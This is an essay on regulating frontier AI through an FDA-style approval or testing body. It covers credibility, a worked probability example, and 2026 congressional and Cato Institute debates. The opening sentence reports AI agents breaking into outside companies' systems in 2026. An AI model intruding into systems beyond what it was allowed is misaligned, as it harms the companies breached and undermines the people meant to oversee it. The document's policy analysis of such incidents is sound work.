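The most useful change is that regulators now have real incidents to study. When AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, investigators could start looking for what the cases had in common, as doctors do with reports of a drug's side effects. But a handful of incidents is far too few for the statistics that drug reviewers use, and companies decide how much to disclose about most of them.

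The table also shows that credibility has limits. Even a highly respected testing body could not tell a company how to pass if nobody had agreed on what a safe model is, and it could not stop a foreign developer from publishing a dangerous model.

### Learning from lighter rules

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could start with lighter rules and learn from them. For three decades before it required safety review, the United States regulated most drugs only after they went on sale, and pharmacologists developed better tests in that time. (Vaccines were an exception, since a 1902 law already gave the government something like a veto over them.) Governments can also tighten light rules later, as Europe did after long having looser drug rules than the United States.

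In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft of the same argument, Carpenter (2024) considers what a government could learn by only requiring developers to register their models. It could find out how good the evidence from a simple disclosure rule is, and whether incident reports reveal patterns. It could estimate what each extra requirement would cost and what it would add. Counting the violations it discovered would also give a minimum for how often developers break the rule. Carpenter thinks AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so an early mistake would do less harm.

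Registration and incident reporting would also help a testing body earn credibility, though the paper does not make this argument. The body would have rules to enforce, and outsiders could judge how fairly and competently it enforced them, as they did with the early FDA.

In June 2026 two members of the House released a draft bill that would start with disclosure. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to deal with catastrophic risks and tell the public about them, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. The ban would make it harder to learn what works, since, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, states act as experiments for one another and strict uniformity gives up some of the lessons. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues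 instead that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing and that a federal law should replace it.

Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a more serious weakness in the gradual approach. The worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from, so the most dangerous models may need strict rules from the start. Nobody can collect the copies of a model that has spread across the internet the way inspectors collected most of the Elixir Sulfanilamide. If the first major incident is that severe, a testing body that has spent years preparing to gain authority after an incident will have prepared for a milder one.

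A disaster could also produce bad rules. Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that regulators reacted to nuclear accidents such as Chernobyl with excessive restrictions that held back a fairly safe source of energy. A respected testing body might be able to calm such a reaction, which is a reason to want credibility even if it brings the body no new power.

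### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers should have to prove advanced models are safe before release, and that a regulator should have the right to audit them. Without such rules, she argues, a company that pays for careful tests is at a disadvantage against one that does not. The FDA removed that disadvantage by making every drug company test. She also believes that approval helped the industry grow by making people trust medicines more. She accepts that the system also makes regulators avoid risk, because the public blames them for bad approvals, and makes small companies depend on large ones that can afford the process.

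She follows the disaster explanation in her history, crediting public scandal over the elixir with turning science into policy. By her account, a trusted agency might matter less than a shocking event. That does not affect her case for approval regulation, which rests on how the system works rather than how it began.

Other people have supported the idea for different reasons. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that he would create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, collected remarks by Altman and other supporters and opponents. It also included a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent supported FDA-style approval for certain AI systems. The poll predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of current opinion.

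AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It concludes that approval before sale is potentially the most powerful point at which to regulate, because companies want to reach the market and must satisfy the regulator first. But it finds the method much better suited to particular uses of AI, such as a medical tool, than to the general models underneath them. Because a tool has a specific purpose, testers can check both whether it is safe and whether it works. Nobody can list a general model's harms in advance, since it has too many possible uses, and the institute suggests that rules for risks to the whole financial system may be a better guide for such models. The proposals in Congress are mostly about general models, which are harder to regulate through approval before sale.

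Opponents fear that a licensing office would serve large companies or politicians. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson call licensing "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". In July 2026 the Cato Institute argued that an official with the power to approve models could punish companies the government disliked, and that the danger is greater for a product that can generate speech. Political appointees intervened in the FDA's vaccine decisions in 2025, which supports this worry.

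Yet the Cato Institute called the White House's informal controls "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". It argued that under a law, officials would have to publish their reasons, companies could appeal, and Congress could supervise. When Anthropic's and OpenAI's models returned to the market that summer, nobody outside the government knew what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. The institute asked Congress to write a law that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do.

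This argument relies heavily on statutes. The FDA's laws did not stop appointees from interfering, as the article implies when it criticizes politically motivated drug reviews. But under those laws a company had an application, a record and a court to appeal to, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately. Supporters and opponents of licensing still disagree about whether the government should have a veto. They have less reason to disagree about public standards and a right of appeal, which would limit any formal veto as well as the informal kind the White House has already used.

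### A worked example

The value of credibility depends on several probabilities multiplied together. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

Suppose that a major AI incident has a 20 percent chance of happening in any year, and that such an incident leads to a law on AI testing half the time. Suppose also that the law gives the main authority to the existing testing body 20 percent of the time if its credibility is low, and 40 percent of the time if it is high. The chance that the body gains authority in a given year is then:

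- with low credibility, 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 percent
- with high credibility, 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.04, or 4 percent

High credibility doubles the testing body's chance of gaining power in a given year, but the body will still probably gain none, because there may be no incident, no law, or a law that favors somebody else.

Suppose the body needs three years to move from low to high credibility. If the incident comes in the second year, its credibility is still low, and its chance of gaining authority is 0.50 × 0.20, or 10 percent. If the incident comes in the fifth year, the chance is 20 percent.

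Nobody knows in advance when the first major incident will come, so the calculation has to cover every year of the decade. The incident has a 49 percent chance of coming in the first three years (1 − 0.8³) and a 40 percent chance of coming in the next seven (0.8³ − 0.8¹⁰). The effort helps only in the second case, so it adds 0.40 × 0.50 × (0.40 − 0.20), or about 4 percentage points, to the body's chance of gaining authority within the decade, raising it from about 9 percent to about 13 percent.

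| Yearly chance of a major incident | Ten-year chance of authority at low credibility | Gain if credibility takes one year to build | Gain if it takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4.0 percent | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |
| 20 percent | 8.9 percent | 6.9 points | 4.0 points |
| 50 percent | 10.0 percent | 5.0 points | 1.2 points |

Building credibility is most valuable in the middle row. If incidents are rare, the decade may pass without one. If they are very likely, the first will probably happen before the body is ready, so speed matters much more. When the yearly chance of an incident is 50 percent, building credibility in one year instead of three makes the effort about four times as valuable. A body that needed three decades, as the FDA did, would gain nothing within the decade considered here.

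The same method can compare building credibility with other preparations. Suppose a well-drafted bill takes one year to write and raises the chance of a law after an incident from 50 to 70 percent, while the body's credibility stays low. If the yearly chance of an incident is 20 percent, the bill adds 2.8 points, less than the 4.0 from three years of building credibility. If the yearly chance is 50 percent, the bill adds 2.0 points and credibility adds 1.2. So people who expect an incident soon have more reason to start with the bill. Each preparation also increases the benefit of the other, because a law helps a body more when that body is likely to be chosen.

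The example leaves out some things that could change the answer. Carpenter's theory implies that a respected agency also makes a law more likely, which would raise the value of credibility. But a tester that had examined the model and missed the danger might lose its credibility as soon as the incident happened. The calculation also measures authority, which is only a means. If better tests prevented the incident, the body would score badly even though it had done its job.

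### What to do before an incident

Testing bodies should publish their methods, as FDA officials did in 1944 and the British institute has done with its software. Publication lets outside scientists challenge the methods, and it answers the Cato Institute's complaint that companies cannot tell what standard they have to meet. Testing bodies can withhold the exact questions, since developers could spoil the test by training a model on them, and any details that would help attackers. They can still explain what they measure, how they score the results and what score they would consider worrying.

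Work on AI tests needs to start before an incident, because a legislature can pass a law within weeks of a disaster but good tests take longer to develop. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing system for AI that borrows from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for all of them, and it recommends that agencies and researchers begin on both before any licensing law exists.

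A record of correct warnings would help a testing body earn the trust of people who cannot judge its methods. Frances Kelsey's questions about thalidomide impressed the public because she had asked them before the news from Germany. AI testers can make their record easier to check by stating, with a date, what a model might do and how likely they think it is. They should also list the warnings that turned out to be wrong, since a body that often predicts disaster will eventually be right. When a developer fixes a weakness before release, the tester should say so afterwards.

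The American centre cannot do this reliably while the White House controls what it publishes, so it needs allies outside the executive branch. Wiley and Kelsey both owed much to allies in Congress. The centre has supporters in both parties. Cantwell, who co-sponsored the bill to write it into law, could chair the Senate Commerce Committee when Democrats take control in January. Pressure from customers may also help. The AI Now Institute notes that doctors and insurers can refuse a drug even after the FDA approves it. If insurers, banks or hospitals asked for a testing body's results before using a model, developers would have a reason to cooperate that did not depend on the president.

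Part of the preparation is building a secure place to study models. To study a model's inner workings, testers need a copy of it, which a foreign government might try to steal. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposed a highly secure computing facility. It estimated that the expanded testing body would need more than 18 months to reach full strength and that setup would cost $155 million to $275 million, far more money than the American centre has ever had. If the centre has no facility like this, a law passed after a disaster could give it duties it couldn't carry out safely.

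The case for drafting a statute in advance is the strongest, because the most episodes support it. Bills were ready before the thalidomide and WorldCom scandals, and Congress passed them within months of the scandals, but the FDA had no bill ready after the L-tryptophan deaths. A useful draft for AI would specify which models it covers, give the testing body rights of access and publication, require companies to report serious incidents, set a deadline for any refusal, and allow an appeal. It should also name the body that runs the tests, since that is easier to settle before a panic than during one.

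The Senate's experience in September 2026 shows how short the opportunity can be. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Five days later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressing for a vote on their own bill. By September 29 the main talks had stopped, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said his committee could not take up the bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). When Stan described the draft in mid-September, the negotiators had not published any text and were still arguing about who should run the tests.
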